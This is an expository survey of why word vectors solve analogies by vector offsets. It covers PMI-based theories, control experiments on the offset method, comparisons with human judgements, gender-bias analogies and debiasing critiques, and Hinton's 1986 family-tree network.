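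$$\frac{P(c \mid \text{king})}{P(c \mid \text{man})} = \frac{P(c \mid \text{queen})}{P(c \mid \text{woman})}$$

Logarithms turn these ratios into differences. Since PMI(w, c) is log P(c | w) − log P(c), the last term cancels when one row is subtracted from another, leaving

$$\text{PMI}(\text{king},c) - \text{PMI}(\text{man},c) = \text{PMI}(\text{queen},c) - \text{PMI}(\text{woman},c)$$

In the table, "king" minus "man" is (2.08, 0, 0, −0.69), where 2.08 is log 8 and −0.69 is log ½. "Queen" minus "woman" is the same, so "king − man + woman" gives exactly the row for "queen", and the four rows form a parallelogram without a neural network or any training.

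Skip-gram's shorter vectors inherit it if the factorisation is exact. The log k also cancels, so for every context word

$$v'_c \cdot (v_{\text{king}} - v_{\text{man}} - v_{\text{queen}} + v_{\text{woman}}) = 0$$

The vector in brackets is at right angles to every neighbour vector. If the neighbour vectors span the space, only the zero vector is at right angles to all of them, so the two offsets are equal. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018) prove this result in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*. They also prove the converse, that under the same conditions an exact parallelogram implies equal ratios.

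The idea goes back to Pennington, Socher and Manning, who in 2014 introduced GloVe, a rival to word2vec that fits vectors to the logarithms of co-occurrence counts. They argued that "queen" solves the analogy because the ratios of co-occurrence probabilities for "king" and "queen" match those for "man" and "woman". Both ratios are near 1 for a neutral context word such as "food", above 1 for "he" and below 1 for "she". But they designed GloVe so that differences between vectors would correspond to such ratios. Arora, Li and colleagues (2015) objected in *RAND-WALK* that this assumes the linear relationship instead of explaining it.

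In real text the ratios match only roughly. For instance, "bee" is much more likely to appear near "queen" than near "woman", but not much more likely to appear near "king" than near "man". A theory of analogies has to explain why the ratios match as well as they do, and why the mismatches don't lead to the wrong answer.

### Why noise might cancel

When Arora and colleagues fitted word vectors to PMI values, the average error in a dot product was 17%. The offset method uses six dot products to score each candidate answer, and the gap between the best candidate and the runner-up is usually smaller than the error, so it seems the method should fail.

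Arora and colleagues start from a hypothetical process that generates text. A "discourse vector" c represents the current topic and drifts slowly, and at each step the process emits word w with a probability proportional to exp(c · v_w). Words whose vectors point the same way therefore tend to appear near each other in the text. Assuming also that the word vectors are spread evenly in all directions, they prove that the PMI of two words is approximately the dot product of their vectors divided by the number of dimensions. This result holds for vectors with few dimensions, whereas Levy and Goldberg's argument needed very many.

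Finding the offset between "king" and "man" resembles fitting a line to data. Each context word gives one noisy equation, and there are only a few hundred unknowns. Because the equations far outnumber the unknowns, most of the noise averages out. The relative error falls by a factor of √(n/d), where n is the number of words and d the number of dimensions. With the 68,430 words used in the experiments and 300 dimensions, that factor is about 15.

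This is a plausible account of how an analogy could survive noise, but it assumes that the ratios match apart from the noise and doesn't explain why they match. Short vectors also can't be the full explanation, because Levy and Goldberg's far longer count vectors could perform as well as skip-gram on the Google test set.

Skip-gram does not fit the assumption of an even spread. Mimno and Thompson (2017), in *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, found that its word vectors occupy a narrow cone pointing away from the neighbour vectors. The cone's width depends on the ratio of real to random examples, and related methods need not produce a cone. The −log k term may explain why skip-gram does. With k = 5, the best dot product for "king" and "throne" is negative even though the two words occur together 2.58 times as often as chance predicts. Most pairs are less closely associated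 than that, so most dot products should be negative, which is easy to achieve by putting the word vectors on one side of the space and the neighbour vectors on the other.

A cone alone doesn't prevent parallelograms, because adding the same vector to every word leaves all the offsets unchanged. But the proof by Arora and colleagues assumes that word vectors are evenly spread, so it doesn't apply to skip-gram vectors, which lie in a cone. They trained their own vectors with a different objective, and the evidence that those were evenly spread was better. If they were, the sum of exp(c · v_w) over all words should hardly depend on the topic c, and for 1,000 random topics it mostly stayed within 10% of its average.

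### Analogies as paraphrases

In *Skip-Gram*, Gittens, Achlioptas and Mahoney (2017) call a word a paraphrase of a set of words if it predicts the same distribution of neighbours as the whole set does. For example, "king" might paraphrase "man" and "royal". They proved that if all words are equally frequent, the vector of a paraphrase is the sum of the vectors in the set. Analogies follow from this result. If "king" paraphrases "man" plus some set R, and "queen" paraphrases "woman" plus the same R, then the offsets king − man and queen − woman both equal the sum of the vectors in R.

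Gittens and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of equal word frequencies is unrealistic, since a few words are extremely common and most are rare. Without that assumption, finding a paraphrase under their theorem means solving a complicated set of non-linear equations. But they point out that Mikolov and colleagues got better results from vector addition after making the word frequencies in the training data more even.

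Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, dropped the assumption and kept track of the errors. In their account, the analogy requires the pair "king, woman" to paraphrase the pair "man, queen". That is, places in the text where "king" and "woman" both appear should have the same mix of surrounding words as places where "man" and "queen" both appear. They derived

$$\text{PMI}_{\text{queen}} = \text{PMI}_{\text{king}} - \text{PMI}_{\text{man}} + \text{PMI}_{\text{woman}} + \text{paraphrase error} + \text{dependence error}$$

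where each PMI term is a word's whole row. The dependence error arises because the words within each pair don't occur independently of each other. Allen and Hospedales expected much of it to cancel between the two pairs. The log k cancels completely, as it does not when one simply adds two skip-gram vectors.

The equation holds for any four words, however unrelated, provided the probabilities in it are not zero, so the theory explains analogies only if the errors are small for real ones. Allen and Hospedales illustrated this claim with "king" and "queen". Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, tested it on a large analogy set, using 100 million characters of Wikipedia. The theory assumes enough text for every word pair it needs to occur, but only 16% of those pairs appeared together within a five-word window. Skip-gram vectors trained on this small corpus,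 with the same window, still solved analogies about as well as expected, even though most of the pairs were missing.

For the pairs that did occur, Fournier and Dunbar ranked 100 million candidate pairs by how closely they paraphrased the first pair of an analogy. If the theory were right, the second pair should have been near the top, but its average rank was between 727,000 and 52 million, depending on the type of analogy. The dependence errors didn't cancel either, and their total was three to nine times the size of the paraphrase error. Although the algebra is sound, it doesn't explain why the offset method works.

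### Which relations should work best

Ethayarajh and colleagues also derived a prediction about which relations should form parallelograms. It uses what they call co-occurrence shifted PMI, which is PMI(x, y) + log P(x, y). Under their assumptions, the higher this value is for two words, the closer their vectors are. Opposite sides of a parallelogram are equally long, so every word pair in such a relation should have the same value.

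Ethayarajh and colleagues checked this on the 14 categories of the Google test set. The more the values varied within a category, the lower the accuracy, with a correlation of −0.70. Common capitals had a variance of 0.345 and an accuracy of 95.4%, while currencies had a variance of 4.0 and an accuracy of 9.2%. They attributed the poor result for currencies to rarity. The median country-currency pair occurs together only 19 times in Wikipedia, compared with about 3,400 times for a country and its capital. But rarity doesn't explain all the differences in accuracy. Cities and their states occur together even more often, about 4,500 times, yet their accuracy was only 74%, while comparatives reached 87% with a median of about 195.

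The theorem behind this prediction requires more assumptions than the proof about ratios. A revised version of the paper lists the assumption that each word's neighbour vector is a positive multiple of its word vector. Ethayarajh and colleagues cite Mimno and Thompson as evidence against Arora and colleagues' assumption that word vectors are evenly spread, but the finding that word vectors point away from the neighbour vectors also conflicts with the positive-multiple assumption. In theory, squared distance is an exact linear function of shifted PMI, but the measured correlation was only about 0.5 in magnitude.

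### Words as bundles of attributes

None of these theories explains why text should have matching ratios. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) propose an answer. They treat a word as a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not and male or female, and assume that each attribute independently affects which other words appear nearby. The idea comes from psychology, where people describe things by listing their features.

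Suppose that two words that agree on royalty occur together 1.5 times as often as they otherwise would, and two that differ, 0.5 times. For gender, let the factors be 1.2 and 0.8. "King" and "queen" agree on royalty and differ on gender, so they occur together 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 times as often as chance predicts. The full table is:

| | king | queen | man | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
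| queen | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| man | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| woman | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

The four-by-four table consists of four copies of the two-by-two gender table, each multiplied by 1.5 if the two words are both royal or both non-royal, and by 0.5 otherwise. This is called a Kronecker product. Going from "man" to "king" changes only royalty, so it triples co-occurrence with each royal word and cuts it to a third with each non-royal word. Going from "woman" to "queen" changes co-occurrence by the same ratios.

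To get short vectors from such a table, one uses its eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a pattern of values, one for each word, that comes out merely rescaled when multiplied by the table, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Take the pattern +1 for "king" and "queen" and −1 for "man" and "woman". The row for "king" gives 1.8 + 1.2 − 0.6 − 0.4 = 2, the other rows give 2 or −2 to match, and so the eigenvalue is 2. The table has four eigenvectors:

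| pattern | eigenvalue | king | queen | man | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the same for all words | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| royalty | 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| gender | 0.8 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| royalty × gender | 0.4 | 0.32 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0.32 |

The last four columns contain the words' coordinates, scaled so that the dot products of the full vectors reproduce the table. The best three-dimensional vectors use only the three patterns with the largest eigenvalues. In these vectors, each attribute has its own direction. "King" minus "man" and "queen" minus "woman" both equal (0, 1.41, 0), so the four words form a parallelogram.

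A fourth dimension breaks the parallelogram, because "king" minus "man" is 0.63 along it and "queen" minus "woman" is −0.63. Taking logarithms of the table fixes this, because the factors for royalty and gender then add instead of multiplying, and the combined pattern gets an eigenvalue of exactly 0. The model therefore explains why PMI works better than the raw ratios. Korchinski and colleagues also found that vectors built from logarithms of Wikipedia's co-occurrence ratios solved more analogies than vectors built from the raw ratios.

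The model also explains a surprising result from 2020, when Chiang and colleagues removed the sentences containing both members of pairs such as "king" and "queen" or "actor" and "actress", and the analogies still worked. In the model, a word's position on the gender pattern depends on its co-occurrence with the whole vocabulary, not just its partner. With eight attributes, the table covers 256 words and has 65,536 cells. Resetting every pair that differs only in gender changes 256 cells, or 0.4%, which hardly changes the leading eigenvectors. When Korchinski and colleagues removed the pairs from Wikipedia's counts, accuracy fell very little.

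Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the failure on currency questions to how rarely the two words of each pair appear together. That is unlikely to be the main reason if analogies still work when the two words never appear together. Currency names may just be rare, or their neighbours may depend on too many other things.

Korchinski and colleagues also dispute Arora and colleagues' assumption that word vectors are evenly spread. In real text, the main eigenvalues of the PMI table vary widely, whereas a perfectly even spread would make them equal. The leading eigenvectors also correspond to recognisable differences in meaning.

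Real words don't fit the model exactly. "Bank" has several meanings, many attributes are not yes-or-no, and most combinations of attributes have no word. The missing words appear to matter least, since analogies in a simulation with 12 attributes still worked after 85% of the words were randomly removed, even with noise added. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) extends the approach to attributes that vary continuously. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) applies similar mathematics to categories within categories, using WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree. The average co-occurrence of two words falls quickly with their distance on the tree.

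### What a parallelogram is evidence of

The attribute model is the most convincing of these explanations because it derives the matching ratios from something simpler and accounts for the experiment with missing pairs. However, it describes vectors that are more regular than real ones. Fournier and Dunbar report that real offsets for the same relation are closer to perpendicular than to parallel, though they are more nearly parallel than the offsets of unrelated pairs.

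Even so, a parallelogram in a network's word vectors is weak evidence that the network has learned a procedure for solving analogies, or any procedure that treats gender or royalty as a separate step. The PMI rows for "king", "man", "woman" and "queen" formed a perfect parallelogram before any training, so any method that compresses co-occurrence counts reasonably well should produce something similar.

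A network may use the pattern even though it came from the text. A program can predict the next word more accurately by using the fact that "his" is more likely after "king" than after "queen", and a single direction for gender is a compact way to store that fact for thousands of words. Korchinski and colleagues note that large language models also contain directions for recognisable concepts, and that researchers can use some of them to control a model's behaviour. One could test whether a particular network uses its gender direction by moving the vector for "king" along it and checking whether the network starts to predict "her".

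## Controls that weakened the analogy evidence, 2016 to 2020

Theories of co-occurrence explain why the offsets between related words might be parallel, but the offset method can also find the right word when they aren't. Between 2016 and 2020, control experiments measured how much of the method's success depends on parallel offsets.

### Solving analogies without the offset

Linzen trained three sets of skip-gram vectors on the same web pages and Wikipedia articles, with context windows of two, five and ten words on each side, and tested them on the Google test set. One control dropped the rule that excludes the question's own words as answers. The word closest to a* − a + b was then b itself in 93% of cases and a* in another 5%, so the typical answer to a question like "Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to what?" was "Oslo".

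When a programmer writes the search to exclude the words in the question, its correct answers are much weaker evidence about how the vectors are arranged. Linzen concedes that a person would also rule out those words.

When b is excluded, the method returns the next-closest word, which is often just b's nearest neighbour. Linzen used several baselines to measure how often this is enough to get the correct answer. One ignores a and returns the word closest to a* + b, and another ignores both a and a* and returns the word closest to b. A more extreme one subtracts the offset from b instead of adding it. For plurals, the word closest to b was correct 70% of the time, and subtracting the offset still gave the correct answer 45% of the time.

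Some invented vectors with two coordinates show how this can happen. Let "banana" be (2, 9) and "bananas" (3, 9), so their offset is (1, 0). Let "river" be (9, 2), "rivers" (9, 3) and "lake" (8, 4). The offset from "river" to "rivers" is (0, 1), which is at right angles to the other one, so these vectors have no common plural direction at all. The cosines are:

| point | river | rivers | lake |
|---|---|---|---|
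| river + offset = (10, 2) | 0.9998 | 0.992 | 0.965 |
| river − offset = (8, 2) | 0.9997 | 0.997 | 0.976 |

"River" is closest in both rows, the input-exclusion rule removes it, and "rivers" wins. The test counts both answers as correct.

Over the whole test set, the offset method beat the baselines by these margins, in percentage points:

| window | offset method | margin over a* + b | margin over b alone |
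|---|---|---|---|
| 2 words | 53% | 41 | 42 |
| 5 words | 60% | 29 | 36 |
| 10 words | 58% | 26 | 33 |

A method that does not use *a* scores 31% with the five-word window, about half the full method's score, but only 12% with the two-word window. The vectors with the lowest score therefore provide the most evidence of consistent offsets, which is a problem for a test meant to rank vectors. The offset method still beat the baselines in every category, so the offset contributes something.

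Linzen also reversed the questions. If the step from a city to its state is always the same, so is the step back, and "Illinois is to Chicago as California is to what?" should be as easy as the original. On average, accuracy fell by 11 points. For US cities it fell from 69% to 17%, plausibly because a state has many cities and no single step can lead to all of them. Accuracy for common capitals also fell, from 90% to 53%, which this can't explain because a country normally has one capital. Across categories, the changes in the offset method's accuracy correlated at 0.72 with the changes for the baseline that uses only b. This suggests that much of the difference comes from how many other words lie close to each kind of word.

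### Harder questions and more distant answers

The Google test set also happened to contain relations that suit the method. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016) built a more balanced test set, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*. BATS has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, combined into 99,200 questions. Ten relations are inflections, such as "student" and "students", and ten are derivations, such as "life" and "lifeless". Ten are lexicographic, the kind a thesaurus records, such as "sofa" and "couch" or "clean" and "dirty". The last ten are encyclopaedic, such as "Athens" and "Greece" or "fox" and "den".

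GloVe vectors trained on about five billion words scored 80.4% on the Google test set but only 28.5% on BATS, even though BATS accepts several answers where more than one is reasonable. Accuracy reached 20% on only three of the ten derivation relations. With another set of vectors, a typical mistake was to answer "cherry is to red as potato is to what?" with "potatoes", as one would expect from a method that mostly searches among the words closest to "potato".

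Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, tested this directly by sorting the BATS questions by the cosine between b and the correct answer b*. These are some of the results for GloVe, with the input-exclusion rule in force:

| cosine of b and b* | share of questions | accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 8.5% | 1.3% |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 13.1% | 7.1% |
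| 0.4 to 0.5 | 15.9% | 17.3% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 10.1% | 56.2% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 3.1% | 85.5% |

Word2vec vectors showed the same pattern. The method therefore works mainly when the answer is already close to b. A word takes part in hundreds of relations, so it can't be close to its plural, its opposite, its colour and its usual habitat all at once. Rogers and colleagues concluded that an analogy score partly measures whether the test happens to use relations whose words are close together in a particular set of vectors.

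Without the input-exclusion rule, overall accuracy on BATS fell from 26.1% to 6.0%, and accuracy on inflections fell from 59.5% to 10.5%. But the rule can also make the test unfairly hard. For example, the answer to "snow is to white as sugar is to what?" is "white", which the rule forbids. In the 0.6% of questions where the second given word (a*) and the correct answer (b*) had a cosine similarity of 0.9 or more, GloVe's accuracy was only 10%.

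Offsets varied even within a very regular relation. Rogers and colleagues asked for the counterpart of "marry" using ten pairs of verbs with and without "re-". Only "apply" and "reapply" led to "remarry". "Acquire" and "reacquire" led to "fiancée", "tell" and "retell" to "betrothed", and "appear" and "reappear" to "marries". The distance from "marry" to "remarry" is the same in all ten questions, so these failures must come from differences between the offsets.

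A method called LRCos did much better than the offset method. It trains a classifier on examples of the kind of word wanted, such as words for women, and then looks for a word close to "king" that the classifier accepts. It scored 44.3% on BATS, and 44.7% with the question words allowed as answers. So the vectors contain information that the offset method misses, although LRCos also learns from many example pairs instead of one. It still depended heavily on distance, and it helps little with relations such as synonymy, where the answers don't form a class.

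Analogy questions also may not have a single correct answer. Rogers and colleagues point out that "den", "savanna" and "zoo" are all defensible answers to "trout is to river as lion is to what?" Newman-Griffis, Lai and Fosler-Lussier (2017) likewise found in *Insights into Analogy Completion from the Biomedical Domain* that the standard test's assumptions about analogies often fail for medical vocabulary.

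Schluter (2018), in *The word analogy testing caveat*, showed that the input-exclusion rule can even change which vectors look best. These are the scores of published GloVe vectors of different lengths on the Google test set:

| numbers per word | with the rule | without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46.2% | 30.4% |
| 100 | 63.2% | 33.5% |
| 300 | 71.9% | 19.4% |

The longest vectors rank first when question words are excluded as answers and last when they are allowed. Allowing them also reduces accuracy less than in Linzen's experiment, where accuracy fell almost to zero, so the size of the effect depends on the vectors. When the method returned a question word, that word was b 99% of the time.

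Schluter also had a theoretical objection. Word2vec and GloVe put words with similar contexts close together, but this doesn't require the vector differences between related pairs to match. If "Dane", "Frenchman" and "Spaniard" form one cluster and "Danish", "French" and "Spanish" another, swapping the vectors of "Dane" and "Frenchman" would break the analogies without changing the average similarity within either cluster. Schluter concluded that correct analogies are more or less a matter of chance. That conclusion is too strong, because training fits each word's own co-occurrence pattern, and the swap would make the fit worse. But the objection is a good reason to be suspicious of the well-known plots of countries and capitals, since lines between any two separate clusters tend to look roughly parallel in the usual two-dimensional projection.

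*On the Information Content of Predictions in Word Analogy Tests* (Montalvão, 2022) measured in bits how much nearness and analogy each help to find the answer. Guessing a word from a vocabulary of 400,000 requires 18.6 bits, where each bit halves the number of candidates. On the Google test set, knowing that the answer is close to b supplied about 15.3 bits, and the offset supplied another 1.8. For lexicographic relations in BATS, using the offset made the search harder by about one bit.

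The comparison understates how useful the offset is. Most of the 15.3 bits rule out words that nobody would consider. For common capitals, the offset added only 1.7 bits, but this raised Montalvão's smoothed measure of accuracy from 25.5% to 80.2%.

### Measuring the offsets directly

These criticisms can mean two things. Either word vectors don't contain regular offsets, or they do and the standard test is a bad way to detect them. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, argued for the second reading. They began by splitting the score into parts. Write $o_a$ for the offset a* − a and $o_b$ for b* − b. Apart from a scaling factor, the score of the correct answer is

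$$(b + o_a) \cdot b^* = b \cdot b^* + o_a \cdot o_b + o_a \cdot b$$

The term $b \cdot b^*$ measures the similarity of the two words in a pair, such as "France" and "Paris". The term $o_a \cdot o_b$ measures whether the two offsets are parallel, which is what the test is supposed to measure. The term $o_a \cdot b$ is the same for every candidate answer. With Google's published word2vec vectors and the BATS relations, $b \cdot b^*$ was by far the largest term. The term $o_a \cdot o_b$ was almost always smaller, but its average was positive for every relation.

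The same algebra explains why b usually wins when the rules allow it. If all vectors have length 1, the correct answer b* beats b only when

$$o_a \cdot o_b > 1 - \cos(b, b^*)$$

Suppose the cosine of b and b* is 0.6. The right-hand side is then 0.4, and the squared length of $o_b$ is 0.8. If $o_a$ is equally long and the cosine between the offsets is 0.3, the left-hand side is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, so b scores higher than the correct answer, b*. For offsets of equal length, b* scores higher than b only if the cosine between the offsets is above 0.5, however similar b and b* are. Fournier and colleagues measured an average cosine of about 0.3 for inflections and lower averages for everything else.

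Fournier and colleagues found that offsets are about as long as the word vectors themselves. Adding one to b leads to an empty region far from every word, where b is just the nearest of many distant words. This corrects a common explanation. Rogers and colleagues and Schluter had suggested that a and a* are often so close that they nearly cancel, leaving an offset too short to get away from b. Two-dimensional sketches, including the one with "river" and "rivers", can't show this geometry well, because two very similar words can't have a long offset in two dimensions.

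How parallel do offsets have to be to count as regular? Zero is the wrong baseline. If country names occupy one region and capitals another, all arrows from the first region to the second point in roughly the same direction, including the wrong one from "France" to "Beijing". Fournier and colleagues therefore compared the true pairs of each relation with shuffled ones, in which each country gets another country's capital. Their pairing consistency score is the probability that a randomly chosen pair of true offsets is more parallel than a randomly chosen pair of shuffled ones. Chance is 0.5. For word2vec the averages were:

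| relations | mean cosine, true pairs | mean cosine, shuffled pairs | pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| inflections | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| derivations | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| encyclopaedic | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| lexicographic | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

Inflections clearly have their own direction, and derivations do to a lesser extent. The encyclopaedic relations, which include capitals and male and female terms, are only slightly above chance on average. Most of their parallelism remains when the words are mismatched. Pairing the start words of one encyclopaedic relation with the end words of another produced offsets that were more parallel (0.260) than those of the true pairs.

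A model that scores higher on the standard test can also have less regular vectors. ConceptNet Numberbatch, a set of vectors built partly from a database of general knowledge, scored 36% on the inflection questions, compared with 69% for word2vec, but its pairing consistency was higher, at 0.924.

The reply by Fournier and colleagues supports a weaker version of the consistent-offset claim. For grammatical relations, the vectors contain a shared direction that distinguishes correct pairs from incorrect ones, but it explains only a small part of the difference between the two words in a pair. There is little evidence of such a direction for facts about the world.

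### Comparing the vectors with people

The parallelogram began as a theory of human reasoning, so it can also be tested against people's answers. For *Parallelograms revisited* (2020), Peterson, Chen and Griffiths collected answers from 486 people to several hundred analogy questions, about 30 per question. The questions covered relations such as part and whole, cause and effect, and worker and tool. For each question, the researchers ranked the whole vocabulary twice, first by closeness to the parallelogram's fourth corner and then by closeness to b alone.

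The simpler rule, closeness to b, did slightly better than the parallelogram. When the two ranked a human answer differently, closeness to b ranked it higher 54% of the time with word2vec and 57% of the time with GloVe. The parallelogram predicted people's most common answer about as well, but was worse at predicting the full range of answers.

People in a hurry may just pick a similar word, so the team also asked 823 people to rate how alike the relations in two word pairs were, from 1 to 7, and excluded 158 who failed attention checks. The cosine between offsets predicted the ratings well for relations like the one between "farmer" and "tractor". It did not predict them at all for similar words, contrasts such as "old" and "young", or pairs such as "harmony" and "discordant", where the second word names a quality the first does not have.

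Further experiments tested for patterns that no fixed offsets could reproduce. The cosine between two offsets is the same in either order, but people's ratings sometimes changed with the order. The average rating was 4.76 for "angry, smile" followed by "exhausted, run", but 2.36 for the reverse order. In the first order, people may think that an angry person doesn't want to smile and an exhausted one doesn't want to run. In the second, they may think first that running makes people exhausted, which doesn't fit smiling and anger. Order had a statistically significant effect in 75 of 500 comparisons, where chance would produce about 25.

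People also rated "nurse, patient" as analogous to "mother, baby", and "mother, baby" to "frog, tadpole", but not "nurse, patient" to "frog, tadpole". Nine of twelve such triads violated the triangle inequality, the rule that two points close to a third can't be very far from each other. Two words can evidently be related in several ways, and context determines which relation people think of. A single offset can't represent this variation, though vectors that change with context might.

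In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) have since partly defended the theory. They suggest that people may recognise good analogies but be poor at producing them. They gave the same 846 questions to six large language models and had people rate the answers. Raters scored the answers from five of the six models higher than the human ones, by up to 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. For "enigma is to puzzlement as explosion is to what?", the models' answer, "shock", got 6.38 and the best human answer, "chaos", got 5.62.

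The models' answers also lay closer to the parallelogram's corner in GloVe's space, and this closeness helped predict the ratings. The models' advantage came from a long tail of poor human answers and disappeared when only the most common answers were counted. So the parallelogram may describe what makes an analogy good better than it describes how people find one. But GloVe is separate from the six models, so its geometry can't show how they reached their answers.

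### Real tasks and repeated training

Mikolov and colleagues had expected vectors with better analogy scores to be more useful in applications. The best-known tests of this kind of assumption used similarity benchmarks instead, which compare the cosine between two words' vectors with people's ratings of how similar the words are. In *Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vectors Fails to Predict Extrinsic Performance*, Chiu, Korhonen and Pyysalo (2016) trained many sets of vectors on 3.8 billion words and compared their scores on ten similarity benchmarks with their usefulness for labelling parts of speech, finding phrases and finding names. Most of the benchmarks predicted usefulness poorly. The researchers partly blamed benchmarks that don't distinguish similar words, like "cup" and "mug", from merely related ones, like "cup" and "coffee".

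*Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2016) listed further faults in how researchers used word-similarity tests. For example, they often tuned their vectors on the same questions they reported results for, and rarely checked whether differences in scores were statistically significant. The paper did not test analogies directly, but analogy scores depend so much on similarity that there is little reason to trust them more as a guide to how useful the vectors are.

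A word's nearest neighbours can also be unstable. In *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, Antoniak and Mimno (2018) repeatedly trained vectors on slightly different samples of the same collections, including court opinions, newspaper articles and online discussions. The words ranked most similar to a given word could change substantially depending on whether the sample included particular documents, especially for small collections. They advised researchers to average over many samples rather than ever rely on a single set of vectors.

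Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018), in *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, measured how many of a word's ten nearest neighbours were the same in two sets of vectors. Even words that occurred 100 to 200 times in the training text often had quite different neighbours in different sets. A single striking neighbour or analogy may therefore be partly due to chance in one training run.

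### The gender-bias analogies

The most influential analogy after "king" and "queen" comes from the title of a 2016 paper by Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*. They used Google's word2vec vectors, trained on news articles, and also reported that "father" is to "doctor" as "mother" is to "nurse". The worry was practical as well as symbolic, because a search engine that used such vectors to rank candidates for a programming job might put men's pages above women's.

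They also looked beyond single examples, searching for all pairs of words that were fairly close together and whose offset pointed in nearly the same direction as the offset between "she" and "he". Ten crowd workers judged each of the top 150 pairs. At least half of the workers considered the pair stereotyped in 29 cases, such as "sewing" and "carpentry", and at least half considered it appropriate in 72 cases, such as "queen" and "king".

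Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2020) replied in *Fair Is Better than Sensational* that the input-exclusion rule prevents "doctor" from being the answer to "man is to doctor as woman is to what?" The program has to return a different word, and any such word will look like a judgement about women. When the researchers allowed the question words as answers, the program returned "doctor". The search for pairs has the same defect. It can never list an occupation that is the same for "he" and "she", because the offset from "doctor" to "doctor" is zero and has no direction.

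Nissim and colleagues also criticised how researchers chose their examples. A researcher who expects bias will choose a query likely to reveal it, and may then report a shocking lower-ranked answer instead of the top one. Readers who see only the reported analogy can't know how many others the researcher tried.

Getting "doctor" for both sexes isn't evidence of fairness, though, because without the rule the method returns b for almost any question. Asked what woman is to if man is to king, it would usually return "king", as in the worked example where "king" had the highest cosine. So the offset method overstates bias when the rule is applied and hides it otherwise. Nissim and colleagues argued that analogies are not a good way to measure human biases in word vectors, but they did not deny that the vectors contain them.

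Better evidence comes from association tests, which don't search for an answer at all. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted a psychological test that measures how quickly people connect two ideas. For vectors, they replaced reaction times with cosines. The association of a word w with a set F of female words rather than a set M of male ones is

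$$s(w) = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F} \cos(w,f) - \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M} \cos(w,m)$$

If "nurse" has an average cosine similarity of 0.40 with words like "she" and "woman" and 0.30 with words like "he" and "man", its score is the difference, 0.10. A word equally close to both sets scores zero, so this test, unlike the analogy test, can give a neutral result. In GloVe vectors, women's names were more strongly associated with family words than men's names were, and men's names were more strongly associated with career words. For 50 occupations, a scaled version of the score correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in the occupation in the United States. The result still depends on the choice of word lists, but a correlation over 50 occupations is much harder to get by picking examples.

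The evidence still supports the claim that word vectors encode associations between gender and occupation found in text, and that these partly match real employment. It no longer supports the claim that "homemaker" is the female equivalent of "computer programmer" in the vectors. Finding out whether an application built on the vectors treats men and women differently requires testing the application itself.

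Bolukbasi and colleagues also proposed a way to remove gender bias from embeddings. They estimated a gender direction from pairs such as "she" and "he", then removed that component from the vector of every word that should be gender-neutral. The share of the top 150 analogies that crowd workers judged to be stereotyped fell from 19% to 6%. But this test used the same kind of analogy search, which measures only differences along a gender offset.

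In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested whether words with similar gender bias still sat close together after debiasing. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in the original vectors and grouped their debiased vectors into two clusters without using gender labels. The clusters matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words. A classifier trained on the debiased vectors of 1,000 biased words also predicted the original bias of other words with 89% accuracy. "Nurse" no longer leans towards "she" along the gender direction, but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver", because removing one direction leaves most of a word's other associations in place.

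## Single units with recognisable roles, 1986 to 2019

While researchers working on analogies studied directions between word vectors, others looked for single units whose roles they could name. Hinton reported an early success in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986), with a network small enough for a person to examine completely.

Hinton contrasted representing a concept with one dedicated unit and representing it with a pattern of activity over many units. Similar concepts can have similar patterns, so what a network learns about one carries over to the others. In earlier demonstrations, the experimenter had chosen these similar patterns by hand, and Hinton wanted to know whether training could produce them.

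The network learned facts about two family trees with the same structure, one English and one Italian, each with twelve people. Given "Victoria" and "has-husband", for example, it had to output "James". Every person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input made Victoria more similar to James than to Emilio. Hinton trained the network with back-propagation, which repeatedly adjusts the connections between units to reduce the difference between the network's output and the right answer. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams presented this procedure the same year, in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986).

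After training, some of the units between input and output had clear roles. One separated the English people from the Italians, and others reflected a person's generation or branch of the family, although no input specified any of these. Such units are useful because they allow rules that cover many facts, such as that a husband belongs to the same generation as his wife.

Hinton preferred not to say that a unit "means" something like "old". Listing the people for whom the unit is active avoids the question of whether the network understands age, and with 24 people the list is short and complete. Nobody can make a complete list for a network that processes ordinary text, so later researchers had to rely on a sample of inputs and their own judgement of what those inputs had in common.

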